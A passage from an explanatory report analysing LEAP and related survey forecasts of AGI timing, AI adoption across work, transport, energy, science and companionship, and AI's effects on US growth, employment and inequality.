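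The best AI systems have drawn level with very good individual forecasters on short-term questions, earlier than any group in LEAP expected AI to take the lead. It is unclear whether they will pull ahead. Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of the LEAP paper, and Sayash Kapoor have predicted that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at geopolitical forecasting, because most of the remaining error comes from chance. A long tie would support their prediction. FRI planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026, which would remove the objection about stale data but not the one about teams.

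AI may also be weaker at conditional forecasts, which LEAP often uses. In an FRI test from about 2025, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers consulted for Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters on conditional questions in 2026.

### Artificial general intelligence

Wave 8 defined AGI as an AI system that anyone can buy and that costs no more than five times as much as equivalent human labour. The system must also outperform the 90th-percentile professional, by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. FRI asked how likely it is that more than half of LEAP panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists, and in what year this would happen if it does.

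The median expert put the probability at 80% and the year at 2050, with a 25% chance of 2039 or earlier and a 75% chance of 2065 or earlier. The median superforecaster also put the probability at 80%, and the year at 2047.

The year is a conditional forecast, so "experts expect AGI in 2050" overstates their confidence. An expert whose answers all match the medians gives AGI a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065. Her probability would reach 50% in about 2057 if it rose evenly between 2050 and 2065. As with the scenarios, the question also concerns the panel's opinion, so someone who expects AGI in 2040 but thinks most panelists will need five years to agree should answer 2045. FRI also describes the question inconsistently. A footnote refers to outperforming "the top human performance", a higher bar than the 90th percentile.

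The definition of AGI explains much of the gap between the 2050 forecast and the forecast that AI will complete 8-hour software tasks by 2030. METR's measure covers one field and accepts failure on one task in five, whereas the AGI definition covers every desk job, so its date depends on the hardest job to automate. Suppose there were 50 desk jobs and AI had a 95% chance of meeting the standard in each by some year. If those chances were independent, AI would have only an 8% chance of meeting it in all 50. The true figure would be higher, because a better model usually improves at many jobs together, but still below 95%.

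The conditions on price and availability can also delay the date. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof came from an internal model that customers could not buy, and it reportedly took millions of dollars' worth of computing. A system like that would not count as AGI until its maker sold it at a competitive price.

Panelists' written reasons from Wave 2 concern mathematics, but they suggest another way both forecasts could be consistent. Some respondents doubted that developers could train a model beyond human level, because such training needs problems whose answers can be scored reliably. Software has automatic tests, so this obstacle hardly affects the 8-hour milestone. Managing people or negotiating a contract has no such tests, and the outcome may take months to appear. Other respondents expected gradual improvements to current models, combined with tools such as Lean, to be enough.

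The mathematical results of late 2026 have weakened the claim that AI needs a new architecture, but they provide little evidence about tasks that nobody can score automatically, because Lean can check proofs automatically. The panel's record has the same limitation. The median expert has been too cautious about contest programming, FrontierMath and probably long software tasks, all of which a computer can mark. These errors are a good reason to expect AGI somewhat earlier than 2050, but they don't justify shifting the date by as much as the benchmark forecasts have missed.

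The AGI forecast also depends on how quickly the length of tasks AI can complete keeps growing. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or eight doublings from 8 hours. At the slow pace implied by the experts' answers for 2027–2030, AI would reach year-long tasks between 2049 and 2056, which fits their AGI date of 2050 well. At seven months per doubling, starting from 8-hour tasks in early 2027, it would reach them before the end of 2031. Someone who accepts the faster pace can still defend 2050, but only by arguing that most professional work differs from a long software task in ways that further doublings won't overcome.

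## Forecasts of how widely AI will be used

People have to use an AI system before it can change the economy, and how much they use it depends on prices, laws and habits as well as on its abilities. LEAP asked about AI use mainly in its first three waves, between June and autumn 2025. The table gives the median expert's forecasts, as reported by Murphy and colleagues, and the baseline that respondents saw.

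| Measure | Baseline | 2027 | 2030 | Middle half of experts, 2030 | Public, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US work hours assisted by generative AI | 2% | 8% | 18% | 9–30% | 10% |
| US ride-hailing trips in driverless cars | 0.27% | 7% | 20% | 10–40% | 12% |
| US electricity used by AI | 1% | 4% | 7% | 5–10% | Similar to experts |
| US adults who use AI for companionship daily | 6% | 10% | 15% | 11–25% | – |
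| Private investment in AI worldwide | $130 billion | $200 billion | $260 billion | $196–400 billion | $183 billion |
| AI-discovered drugs' share of new-drug sales in the US | 0% | 1.6% | 5% | 2–10% | Similar to experts |
| Papers in physics, materials science and medicine that engage with AI | 2–3% | – | 25–30% | 15–50% | 20–24% |

### Hours of work

FRI plans to settle the work-hours question with the Real-Time Population Survey, in which a nationally representative sample of Americans report their use of generative AI (AI that produces text, images or code). The share of work hours assisted by AI is far lower than the share of workers who use it, because many use it only occasionally. In late 2024, 23% of employed respondents had used generative AI for work in the previous week, but only 9% used it every working day, and AI assisted between 1.6% and 6.6% of all work hours.

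When the survey gives a range, FRI will take the midpoint as the answer. If the range stays as wide relative to its midpoint, a midpoint of 18% in 2030 would mean the true figure could be anywhere from about 7% to 29%.

LEAP's respondents saw a 2% baseline and a background text that gave a range of 1.3% to 5.4%, with a midpoint of about 3.4%. The median expert forecast 4% for the end of 2025. The revised midpoint for November 2024 is 4.1%, so on the revised figures, the growth experts expected by the end of 2025 had already happened before they answered.

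How far this undermines the 18% forecast depends on how respondents arrived at it. Some may have estimated growth as a multiple of the 2% baseline. The forecast is nine times that baseline, and nine times 4.1% is 37%, a higher figure than three-quarters of the experts expected. Others may have estimated directly how many jobs could use AI and for how much of the day. Their forecast would still be 18%, but hours would have to grow by only about 27% a year to reach it, instead of 42%.

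Many of the written reasons concern whether certain jobs can use AI at all, which suggests that the baseline was not the only influence on the forecast. Reaching 37% by 2030 would also be very hard. One respondent cited an estimate that software built on language models could speed up 47% to 56% of all work tasks. If tasks take equal time, AI would have to assist with at least two-thirds of those tasks. With the right baseline, the panel would probably have forecast more than 18% but well short of 37%.

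Another weakness of the measure is that it can fall as AI does more of the work. One expert gave the example of a brief that takes five hours to write. If AI reduces the task to half an hour, the survey should arguably record half an hour of assisted work, which is 1.25% of a 40-hour week rather than 12.5%. If the employer then eliminates the worker's job, those hours disappear from the survey. A low figure in 2030 could therefore mean that workers rarely use AI or that AI has replaced much of their work.

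Respondents with high forecasts expected AI to spread through software that offices already use, such as email, calendars and document editors. They also expected competition to force slow companies to adopt it, and graduates who had used AI at university to keep using it at work. Those with low forecasts replied that most organisations change slowly and that bartenders and plumbers have little need for generative AI. Some high forecasters disagreed even about manual work, arguing that builders could use AI for safety checks and planning.

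Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025) report in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* that they have repeated the survey every quarter since August 2024 and now publish a tracker of adoption at work and elsewhere. The share of hours would need to be a little under 6% at the end of 2026 to match the median expert's path.

A Pew Research Center survey found that 49% of US adults use AI chatbots, up from 33% a year earlier, according to Windows Report's *AI Goes Mainstream as 49% of U.S. Adults Use Chatbots*. That is an increase of almost half, while the experts' forecast for work hours requires growth of about 41% a year between 2025 and 2027. The survey supports the forecast only weakly, because people who use chatbots just outside work count as users but add nothing to work hours.

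### White-collar jobs

In Wave 1, FRI asked how the number of US jobs would change between the start of 2025 and the start of 2031. Six occupations represented white-collar work: financial managers, human resources specialists, architects, lawyers, public relations specialists and software developers. The median expert forecast that jobs in the six combined would grow by 2%, compared with 6.8% if the recent linear trend continued. A quarter of the experts expected a loss of 4% or more, and another quarter a gain of 5% or more.

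FRI didn't ask how many jobs there would be without AI, so the difference of 4.8 points is not a forecast of how many jobs AI will eliminate. An expert could answer 2% because they expect a recession and no effect from AI, or because they expect a boom that AI partly cancels out. Many respondents mentioned AI in their reasons, but they disagreed about the direction of its effect. Some pointed to layoffs at technology companies, while others expected cheaper services to attract enough extra customers to keep employment growing.

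The size of the predicted slowdown also depends on which trend is used for comparison. Respondents saw only the latest annual growth rate, 1.61%, which would compound to 10% over six years. A respondent who started from that rate and answered 2% was predicting a sharper slowdown than the comparison with 6.8% suggests.

Software developers make up 37% of the workers in the six occupations, so the forecast depends heavily on them. If the number of developers fell by 10%, the other five occupations would have to grow by 8.9% for the total to rise by 2%. AI has also improved fastest for developers, and their number fell slightly in the year to May 2024 while the total for the six occupations grew.

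Experts, superforecasters and the public did not expect significant losses in blue-collar or service jobs. Respondents considered manual work in unpredictable places the hardest to automate, and some expected data centre construction to create more of it. They disagreed more about services, which include both growing and shrinking occupations. In the year to May 2024, the number of customer service representatives fell by 4.6% and the number of registered nurses rose by 3.4%, while FRI's five service occupations together grew by 0.4%.

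### Driverless trips

The ride-hailing question counts trips in cars that drive without human help, even if only in certain areas or weather. No official body publishes the share, so FRI estimated it. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported 250,000 paid rides a week in April 2025, or about 36,000 a day. Americans took about 13.6 million ride-hailing trips a day in 2024, which makes Waymo's share 0.27%.

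The median expert expected 7% in 2027 and 20% in 2030. To match those forecasts, the share would have to almost triple every year until the end of 2027, then grow by about 40% a year. The median superforecaster expected 2% in 2027 and 8% in 2030.

One respondent's figures show how large a robotaxi fleet the experts' 2027 forecast would require. Waymo had about 1,500 cars, averaging 24 trips a day each, and planned to have 3,500 by 2026. At the same rate, 3,500 cars would provide 0.6% of US trips. The forecast share of 7% would take about 40,000 cars, so the fleet would have to grow more than elevenfold in 2027 alone. Waymo could hardly expand that fast, so the forecast relies on another company, most plausibly Tesla, turning cars it already mass-produces into robotaxis. Some experts expected this, but others saw well under a 25% chance that all the cars Tesla makes would be able to work as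 robotaxis straight from the factory.

The superforecaster Dan Mayland told Reynolds that he had assumed the share would roughly double each year, from 2.2% in 2027 to 17.3% in 2030. He said driverless technology improves quickly but reaches the streets slowly, because companies have to expand city by city and deal with separate regulations. He also worried that a serious accident could provoke a backlash. A single year without growth would halve his 2030 forecast to about 9%, close to the superforecasters' median of 8%.

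The experts disagreed about whether self-driving experience in a city like Phoenix would carry over to one like Boston. Optimists expected more trips to produce more data, which would make the cars safer and attract more passengers. Sceptics replied that Waymo has to adapt its system to each region and has started in cities with little ice or snow. Its rides also cost 30–40% more than Uber's or Lyft's, according to one respondent. Mayland's doubling is the more reasonable guess for 2027, because it would require about 12,000 cars rather than 40,000. By 2030, the two forecasts are close despite their different paths, at 20% for the experts and 17.3% for Mayland.

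### Electricity and investment

FRI estimated that AI used 1% of US electricity in 2024. Its question covers all electricity used by servers specialised for AI, whatever they are used for, because nobody can easily observe what each server is doing. The median expert forecast 7% for 2030, about one and a half times what all US data centres used when FRI wrote the report. For 2040, the median expert forecast 12%, almost as much as Texas uses, and the median superforecaster forecast 10%.

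Respondents had several projections to start from. One was that all data centres would use 6.7–12% of US electricity by 2028, and another was that they would use 4.6–9.1% by 2030. Epoch AI had suggested about 10% by 2030 for AI alone. The median expert forecast that AI would use 4% in 2027, which is 33–60% of the total projected for data centres in 2028.

Later plans for data centres suggest that 7% could be too low. The United States uses roughly 4,100 terawatt-hours of electricity a year, and 7% of that is about 33 gigawatts (GW) of continuous demand. BloombergNEF forecast in 2026 that the country would have 118 GW of data centres by 2030, and AI servers would reach 7% if they drew 28% of that capacity on average. Data centres don't run at full load, many do other work, and some of the projects will never open, but reaching 7% no longer requires an exceptional amount of construction.

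Forecasters who gave low estimates of AI's share of electricity use expected more efficient chips and models, or thought companies would build abroad. Those who gave high estimates expected companies to spend any savings on more computing, just as more efficient steam engines increased demand for coal. Some respondents also noted that AI's share depends on total consumption, so electric cars could lower it even as AI used more electricity.

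The investment question covers less than its name suggests. FRI uses figures from Our World in Data, a statistics website, that count money going to AI start-ups that have raised over $1.5 million. The figures leave out what listed companies spend on their own research and, probably, on data centres, so companies such as Google and Microsoft could double their AI budgets without changing the answer.

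The median expert expected investment to double from $130 billion in 2024 to $260 billion in 2030, or about 12% a year. Several respondents noted that it had grown by over 30% a year since 2013, so most experts assumed a marked slowdown. One respondent projected $355 billion for 2030 by extending recent growth in a straight line, and $997 billion by assuming a constant percentage growth rate. Reasons for low forecasts included a recession, a bursting bubble, and mature companies no longer needing private money.

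A few companies can determine this total. With all other investment at its 2024 level, the total would pass the 2030 forecast if three AI laboratories each raised an extra $45 billion in one year. Investment seems likely to exceed $260 billion at some point before 2030, but the question concerns 2030 itself, and a bubble could have burst by then.

### Science and medicine

The forecast for scientific papers is based on a 2024 study by researchers at Harvard and the University of Chicago, who counted papers whose abstracts contain a term such as "deep neural network". In 2022, these made up 2–3% of papers in each of physics, materials science and medicine. The median expert expected the share to reach 25% in physics and 30% in the other two fields by 2030.

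FRI describes this as growth about five times faster than between 1985 and 2022, which makes the forecast sound bolder than it is. Many respondents noted that the share had roughly tripled between 2018 and 2022. If it kept tripling every four years, it would rise from 3% to 27% by 2030, so the median expert expected little more than a continuation of the recent trend.

The measure is also a poor guide to how many scientists use AI. It counts a paper that criticises AI in hospitals, but not a physics paper whose analysis code was written with a chatbot, unless the abstract mentions AI. Several respondents expected AI to become so ordinary that authors would stop mentioning it, as they rarely mention using a computer. The share of AI-engaged papers could then level off while use kept rising.

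For medicine, FRI asked what share of the sales of recently approved drugs (those approved in the year in question or the year before) would come from drugs discovered with substantial help from AI methods developed after 2022. The median expert forecast 25% for 2040, and the middle half of the experts fell between 10% and 50%. The median member of the public forecast 15% and the median superforecaster 45%. This was the only subject on which superforecasters were clearly more optimistic than experts.

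Even the 5% for 2030 is doubtful because drug trials are slow. In the decade to 2020, drugs took an average of 10.5 years to get from their first human trial to approval. At that speed, a drug approved in 2029 or 2030 would have entered trials in about 2019, before the methods in the question existed. An AI-discovered drug could count for 2030 only if it went through trials far faster than usual or if FRI's judges interpreted the definition loosely. Drugs approved in 2039 or 2040 would need to enter trials by about 2029, which is much easier.

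According to a study that FRI showed respondents, 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs succeeded in Phase I trials, which mainly test safety, compared with a usual rate of 40–65%. In Phase II, which tests whether a drug works, about 40% succeeded, no better than usual. AI may therefore be better at designing safe molecules than at finding ones that cure a disease.

At least one low forecast rests on a misreading. FRI's background text reported that 15 of about 160 AI drug programmes (9.3%) had products in clinical trials. A respondent took this to mean that AI had discovered 9% of all drugs entering trials and predicted a share slightly above 9% ten years later. But 9.3% is the share of AI programmes that had reached trials, which doesn't show what share of all drugs entering trials AI had discovered.

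Sales also vary greatly between drugs. If AI had discovered one of 100 recently approved drugs and that drug sold ten times as much as each of the others, AI's share of sales would be 9% rather than 1%. The wide range for 2040 partly reflects this uncertainty and partly the definition. Many forecasters who gave high estimates expected AI to be a standard tool in drug discovery by then, in which case nearly every new drug might qualify.

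### Companionship

In a July 2025 poll by AP-NORC, a research centre, 6% of US adults reported using AI for companionship at least once a day, and 16% had ever used it that way. Among adults under 30, 25% had. The median expert expected daily use for companionship to reach 15% of adults by 2030 and 30% by 2040. The public expected 20% by 2040.

AP-NORC let respondents decide what companionship meant. FRI will accept later polls that ask about companionship, emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships. A person who chats with an assistant about a bad day might say no to AP-NORC's question and yes to a broader one. The reported share could therefore rise from 6% without any change in behaviour, and some of the expected growth may reflect the wider wording.

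Forecasters who gave high estimates for the use of AI companions cited loneliness, better memory in AI systems and the habits of teenagers who will soon be adults. One compared AI companions to Facebook, which about half of US adults used daily in 2021. The comparison is weak, because people join a social network to reach friends already on it, while an AI companion doesn't become better company as more people use it. Forecasters who gave low estimates thought most people would find AI companions unfulfilling, and some expected regulation in response to suicides linked to chatbots.

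### What could slow adoption

In Wave 2, panelists described in their own words what might hold AI back. FRI sorted their answers into nine barriers. In Wave 3, it asked what share of the panel would say, at the end of 2030, that each barrier had significantly slowed adoption compared with popular expectations in 2025.

| Barrier | Median expert's forecast | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
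| Unreliable AI, including invented answers | 40% | 20–60% |
| Difficulty of fitting AI into a company's systems and routines | 40% | 15–60% |
| Restrictive regulation | 30–35% | 20–60% |
| Poor or unavailable data | 30–35% | 15–60% |
| Cultural resistance, such as fear of job losses | 30–35% | 15–45% |
| Lack of skills | 20–25% | 10–50% |
| Cost | 20–25% | 10–50% |
| Too few uses | 20–25% | 10–40% |
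| Backlash against social and environmental harm | 20–25% | 10–30% |

No barrier's median reaches 50%, but the experts could still have expected slow adoption, because a panel can agree that adoption was slow and divide its votes among the causes. The nine medians add up to about 270%, so if the votes matched them, the average panelist would blame between two and three barriers. Like the figures for the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios, these are forecasts of votes, and the votes depend on what panelists in 2030 remember of expectations in 2025.

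The public gave lower figures than experts did for the two barriers that experts ranked highest, 20% for fitting AI into companies and 25% for unreliability. Many experts stressed that after buying an AI system, a company may need to redesign its procedures and replace old software, and that some of the employees who must do this fear the new system will replace them.

In physical work, AI's use is limited by its abilities. The median expert in Wave 2 expected half the panel to agree in 2030 that AI's difficulty with robotics and physical surroundings was still a serious limitation. The middle half of the answers ran from 30% to 75%. One roboticist blamed a shortage of training data, which developers can collect at scale only by deploying robots in real places. Optimists replied that Waymo cars are already robots.

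Much of the disagreement over adoption is about whether better AI will remove the barriers by itself. One optimist argued that ChatGPT's rapid spread showed that more capable AI overcomes these barriers, and that investors might buy companies that are slow to adopt AI and make them use it. Sceptics pointed out that large business software projects often fail even when the software works. ChatGPT's success is good evidence about adoption by individuals, who can start using it in minutes, but much weaker evidence about adoption by hospitals or banks, which have to decide who is responsible when the system is wrong.

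## Economic growth with and without rapid AI progress

Wide use of AI raises economic growth only if people produce more with it than they would have without it. Karger and colleagues designed their economic survey to forecast this effect. In late 2025 and early 2026, the 121 experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public who gave probabilities for the three scenarios also forecast the state of the US economy in 2030 and 2050. They made each forecast four times, once unconditionally, based on everything they believed about AI and the rest of the world, and once assuming each of the three scenarios. The differences between a person's four answers show how much that person thinks AI progress matters to the economy.

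Of the 69 economists, 24 work on the economics of AI, 43 work on growth and technological change, and two came from a list of very prominent economists that included Nobel laureates. The participants were younger and more often European than the economists on the invitation list, so Karger and colleagues weighted their answers by experience and continent. Experts earned $100 an hour for five to ten hours of work. They could also win prizes for the best written rationales, whereas LEAP's prizes reward accuracy. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to reconsider answers that contradicted one another, which changed the groups' results only slightly.

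### Growth forecasts

The forecasts are for inflation-adjusted growth in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year. The 2030 figures are average annual growth from 2025 to 2029, and the 2050 figures are average annual growth from 2045 to 2049.

| Median forecast of annual GDP growth | Unconditional | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, 2030 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.6% | 3.3% |
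| AI industry and policy experts, 2030 | 2.5% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 3.7% |
| Superforecasters, 2030 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 3.7% |
| Public, 2030 | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.7% | 3.5% |
| Economists, 2050 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| AI industry and policy experts, 2050 | 3.0% | 2.6% | 4.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters, 2050 | 2.5% | 2.2% | 2.6% | 4.0% |
| Public, 2050 | 3.0% | 2.2% | 3.0% | 4.5% |

The economists' median of 2.5% is barely above the recent five-year average of 2.39% but higher than most other forecasts. Karger and colleagues put the typical baseline of government agencies and private forecasters at 2.0% for the next few years and 1.7% for the long run. Of the nine forecasts they compare for 2025–2029, only the White House budget office's, at 2.8%, is above the economists' median. The long-run gap may be larger than the 1.7% baseline implies, because the two projections they found for the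 late 2040s are 1.3% and 1.6%.

The economists forecast 2.0% growth for 2030 in the slow scenario, the same as the official baseline. Their overall forecast is half a point higher than the baseline because they think AI may progress faster than in that scenario. Weighting their three scenario forecasts by the average probabilities they assigned gives 0.39 × 2.0 + 0.47 × 2.6 + 0.14 × 3.3, or about 2.5%. Even in the rapid scenario, they typically forecast only 3.3%, so strong AI and ordinary growth are compatible in their answers.

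The 3.3% forecast is bolder than it looks, because it covers the five years to the end of 2029, while the scenarios describe what AI can do at the end of 2030. The first of those five years was also over or nearly over when respondents answered. If growth averaged 2.5% in 2025 and 2026, it would have to average 3.8% over the next three years, before AI reached the level described in the rapid scenario. The forecasts for 2045–2049 are a better guide to what economists think very capable AI would do, since companies would by then have had about 15 years to use it.

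For those years, the median economist expects 3.5% annual growth in the rapid scenario, and the median for all experts is 4.0%. The typical economist's 10th to 90th percentile range is 1.0% to 7.0%, according to Karger and colleagues. The last ten-year period of US growth above 3.5% was 1992 to 2001. Growth averaged 4.06% between 1951 and 1973, but the population was also growing faster then, so 3.5% in the 2040s could mean a larger gain per person. Every group's median is far below the growth of about 30% a year that some economists have discussed as a possible effect of advanced AI.

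### What an extra point of growth adds up to

An economy that grows by 2.5% a year doubles every 28 years and is 1.025²⁵ = 1.85 times as large after 25 years. At 3.5% a year, it doubles every 20 years and is 1.035²⁵ = 2.36 times as large after 25 years, or 27% larger than the slower economy. Karger and colleagues get a slightly smaller difference of 25% because the economists' forecast for rapid progress starts at 3.3% and reaches 3.5% only in the late 2040s. They assume that growth changes in a straight line between the two dates and calculate an economy of $54.7 trillion in 2050 after rapid progress, compared with $43.7 trillion in the unconditional forecast. The difference is about as much as the US economy has grown since 2016 in percentage terms.

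The straight line is an assumption, because respondents gave no forecasts for 2030 to 2044. One economist in the survey said AI would raise growth most while industries were adopting it and less afterwards. On that view, growth could be high in the 2030s and back to normal by 2045. If growth averaged 6% for ten years and followed the straight line in the other years, the economy would end up about 27% larger than in the rapid projection. That would still be consistent with every forecast in the table.

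### Productivity

In the rapid scenario, the median economist expects output per hour to grow by 4.0% a year in the late 2040s, compared with 2.5% unconditionally. That is a gain of 1.5 points, but GDP growth would rise by only one point because fewer people would be working. The GDP forecasts therefore understate how much economists expect rapid progress to raise workers' productivity.

Total factor productivity measures the growth that extra labour and capital don't explain, so it leaves out gains in output per hour that come just from buying more machines. The median economist expects its growth to rise from a baseline of 0.97% a year to 1.2% by 2030 and 1.5% by 2050. In the rapid scenario, all the groups' medians are 1.9–2.0% for 2030 and 2.2–2.5% for 2050. Karger and colleagues compare the unconditional forecasts with the information technology boom of the late 1990s, which arguably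 added 0.65 points a year. They describe the expected acceleration as half that size by 2030 and equal to it by 2050, but measured from 0.97%, the gains are 0.23 and 0.53 points, which is closer to a third and four-fifths.

Professional forecasters outside the survey have also become more optimistic. *Can Professional Forecasters See Productivity Revolutions Coming?* (Kishor, 2026) reports that the median ten-year forecast for productivity growth in the Survey of Professional Forecasters rose from 1.3% in 2023 to 1.8% in early 2026. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so forecasters already knew about it when they gave the 1.3% figure. Their new forecast is still slightly below the 1.94% growth in output per hour that Karger and colleagues use as their 2025 baseline. Forecasters may have raised it to reflect recent growth rather than because they expect AI to increase growth further.

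### Work

The labour-force participation rate is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one. It was 62.6% in January 2025. The median economist expects it to be 61.0% at the start of 2030 and 58.3% at the start of 2050. In the rapid scenario, the median forecasts are 59.3% and 55.0%. The annual rate has not been below 60% since the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid work. The economists are unsure about the 2050 figure in the rapid scenario, and their typical 80% interval runs from 45.5% to 61%.

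Karger and colleagues attribute about 10 million lost jobs to AI in the rapid-progress scenario. They start from a labor force participation rate of 62%, which would fall to 55% after rapid progress and to 59.2% after slow progress. The difference of 4.2 points, multiplied by 270 million adults, is about 11 million people, which they round down.

This calculation assumes that AI displaces nobody in the slow scenario, even though AI in that scenario can do half of all day-long freelance programming jobs. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes economic projections for Congress, expects a labour force participation rate of 62.1% in the late 2040s, almost three percentage points above the economists' forecast for the slow scenario. Either the economists are more pessimistic than the CBO about ageing and immigration, or they expect even slow AI progress to push people out of work.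 Compared with the CBO's projection, the economists' forecast for rapid progress implies about 19 million fewer people in the labour force. These people need not all have lost jobs, since someone who retires at 50 because her shares have risen sharply also lowers the participation rate.

Economists expect few of these people to be counted as unemployed, because the unemployment rate includes only people who are looking for work. The economists' median forecast for unemployment in 2050 is 5% unconditionally and 6% after rapid progress. AI industry and policy experts expect 8% after rapid progress.

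Manual workers do worse in these forecasts than in LEAP's first wave, where respondents expected no significant losses in blue-collar jobs. The median economist expects skilled trade and industrial occupations to make up 11% of the labour force in 2050, or 8% after rapid progress, which would be a historical low. In the rapid scenario, white-collar occupations stay at 20–21% and care and service occupations grow to 57%. Most economists expected blue-collar jobs to decline by 2030 even without assuming rapid progress. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between which occupations economists expected to grow and a standard measure of how exposed each one is to language models. Economists may have been thinking about robots, ageing and trade as much as about language models.

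### Wealth and income

The richest tenth of US households owned 71.2% of the country's wealth in 2023. The median economist expects them to own 75% in 2050 overall, and 80%, a level last seen in 1939, if AI progresses rapidly. Superforecasters expect rapid progress to make little difference, forecasting 74.5% overall and 75.0% with rapid progress.

Economists also expect workers' share of output to fall from about 55% to 50% by 2050, or to 45% after rapid progress. Total pay would still be about 13% higher with rapid progress, since workers would receive 45% of a projected GDP of $54.7 trillion rather than 50% of $43.7 trillion, and fewer people would share it.

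In the median forecasts, rapid AI progress benefits the typical household much less than the economy as a whole. The median economist expects median household income, adjusted for inflation, to rise from $80,610 in 2023 to $93,175 in 2050, or to $100,000 with rapid progress. Rapid progress would make the economy 25% larger but raise median household income by only 7%. These medians come from separate questions, so no single economist necessarily holds all these views, but the forecasts all show gains from rapid progress. Among economists, 72% support retraining for displaced workers and 14% support a federal job guarantee, compared with 57% of the public who favour the guarantee.

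### Why economists expect strong AI and ordinary growth

Karger and colleagues used a language model to identify the main themes in the respondents' written rationales, then checked them by hand. The economists' most common reason for expecting modest growth was slow diffusion. Electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Some added that companies have to spend heavily on data centres and software before productivity improves.

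The economists' forecasts of AI use are consistent with this explanation. Their median forecast is that generative AI will assist 10.1% of US work hours in 2030, or 24.2% if AI progresses rapidly. The median LEAP expert's unconditional forecast was 18%. The economists' unconditional forecast was lower even though they were shown a higher baseline than LEAP's respondents, 3.35% compared with 2%. The two panels consist of different people, but the comparison weakens the case that LEAP's outdated baseline made its forecast much too low.

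Other economists pointed to physical limits, since power stations, chip factories and data centres take years to build. They also expected trade wars, climate change, an ageing population and lower immigration to cancel out part of AI's contribution. A few said growth could even suffer in the rapid scenario, for reasons such as social unrest, war or large numbers of people leaving work. Several doubted that a rich country could sustain growth above 10%, because none ever has.

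Growth is limited if AI raises output in only some industries, even if they adopt it quickly. If AI doubled output over ten years in industries that make up a fifth of the economy, and nothing else changed, total output would rise by 20%, adding about 1.8 percentage points to annual growth. Prices in those industries would probably also fall, shrinking their share of the economy, so their further gains would add less to growth. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Annual growth of 10% or more therefore requires AI to transform most of the economy at once, including construction, care and transport.

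Karger and colleagues report that some respondents whose unconditional growth forecasts for 2030 were in the top fifth expected breakthroughs in science, technology and governance to raise productivity to unprecedented levels before 2030, outweighing demographic and political problems. Others in this group thought GDP might stop being a useful measure, because it was unclear whether production in space would count towards it or whether the United States would still exist.

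The claim about breakthroughs is weak for 2030, because even an excellent discovery has to pass through trials, factories and regulators, which takes about a decade for a new drug. The claim is much stronger for 2050, which allows time for those steps. However, the median economist's growth forecast for the rapid scenario rises only from 3.3% to 3.5% between the two dates, which is hard to explain by slow diffusion alone. If delay were the main obstacle, growth should pick up substantially once the delay had passed, unless the boom had already ended by 2045.

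### LEAP's answers to the same questions

In LEAP's February 2026 wave, 231 experts (54 economists, 126 AI industry and policy experts and 51 computer scientists) forecast GDP growth, participation and wealth as well as the scenarios. The table gives their median forecasts of GDP growth after rapid AI progress.

| Group | Economic survey, 2030 | LEAP, 2030 | Economic survey, 2050 | LEAP, 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
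| Economists | 3.3% | 3.0% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
| AI industry and policy experts | 3.7% | 4.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Computer scientists | – | 5.0% | – | 5.5% |
| All experts | 3.5% | 4.0% | 4.0% | 5.0% |
| Superforecasters | 3.7% | 3.5% | 4.0% | 3.4% |
| Public | 3.5% | 3.8% | 4.5% | 5.0% |

Karger and colleagues find little difference between the surveys' economic forecasts. The median unconditional growth forecasts across all experts are 2.7% in LEAP and 2.5% in the economic survey for 2030, and 3.0% and 2.9% for 2050. LEAP's median economist put the chance of rapid progress ten percentage points higher, but if rapid progress adds about one point to growth, this raises the unconditional forecast by only a tenth of a point.

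The one-point gap for all experts in 2050 is more substantial, since growth of 5% instead of 4% for 20 years makes an economy 21% larger. Much of the gap comes from who answered. Economists, the most cautious profession, make up 57% of the experts in the economic survey but only 23% in LEAP. The questions may also have differed. *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts*, a 2026 post on the blog Bayesian Investor by a superforecaster who took part in both surveys, says LEAP asked about average growth from 2030 to 2050, while the economic survey asked about the last five years of that period. A forecaster who expects a boom in the 2030s would give LEAP a higher number.

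Computer scientists and economists gave similar answers in LEAP's early waves, which asked mostly about AI's abilities and use, but their forecasts for the whole economy differ much more. If AI progresses rapidly, a quarter of the computer scientists expect growth of at least 9.3% a year by 2030, while a quarter of LEAP's economists expect at least 4.8%. In the same scenario, the computer scientists' median forecast for labor force participation in 2050 is 50%, compared with the economists' 55%, and a quarter of the computer scientists expect 30% or less.

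### Disagreement about AI and disagreement about its effects

Published estimates of AI's effect on growth vary far more than the survey's medians do. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists estimates of extra annual growth that range from 0.07 percentage points, by the economist Daron Acemoglu, to 18 points, by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30 points, in a model from Epoch AI. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (AI Frontiers, 2026) puts the gap between the lowest and highest forecasts at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035.

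Tom Cunningham, an economist, concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics", a claim that Karger and colleagues quote and dispute. The calculations behind the published estimates support him. Acemoglu assumes that AI can affect 20% of tasks and that companies will find it profitable to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks, within ten years. Saving 27% of labour costs on those tasks, or roughly 15% of their total costs, raises productivity by 0.7% over the decade. Korinek and Suh assume that AI can do every task within 20 years. Swapping the 4.6% and 100% figures between the two models would give very different answers.

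Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim on their respondents by splitting up the variance of the growth forecasts. If Y is GDP growth and S is the scenario that comes true, the law of total variance states that

Var(Y) = E[Var(Y | S)] + Var(E[Y | S]).

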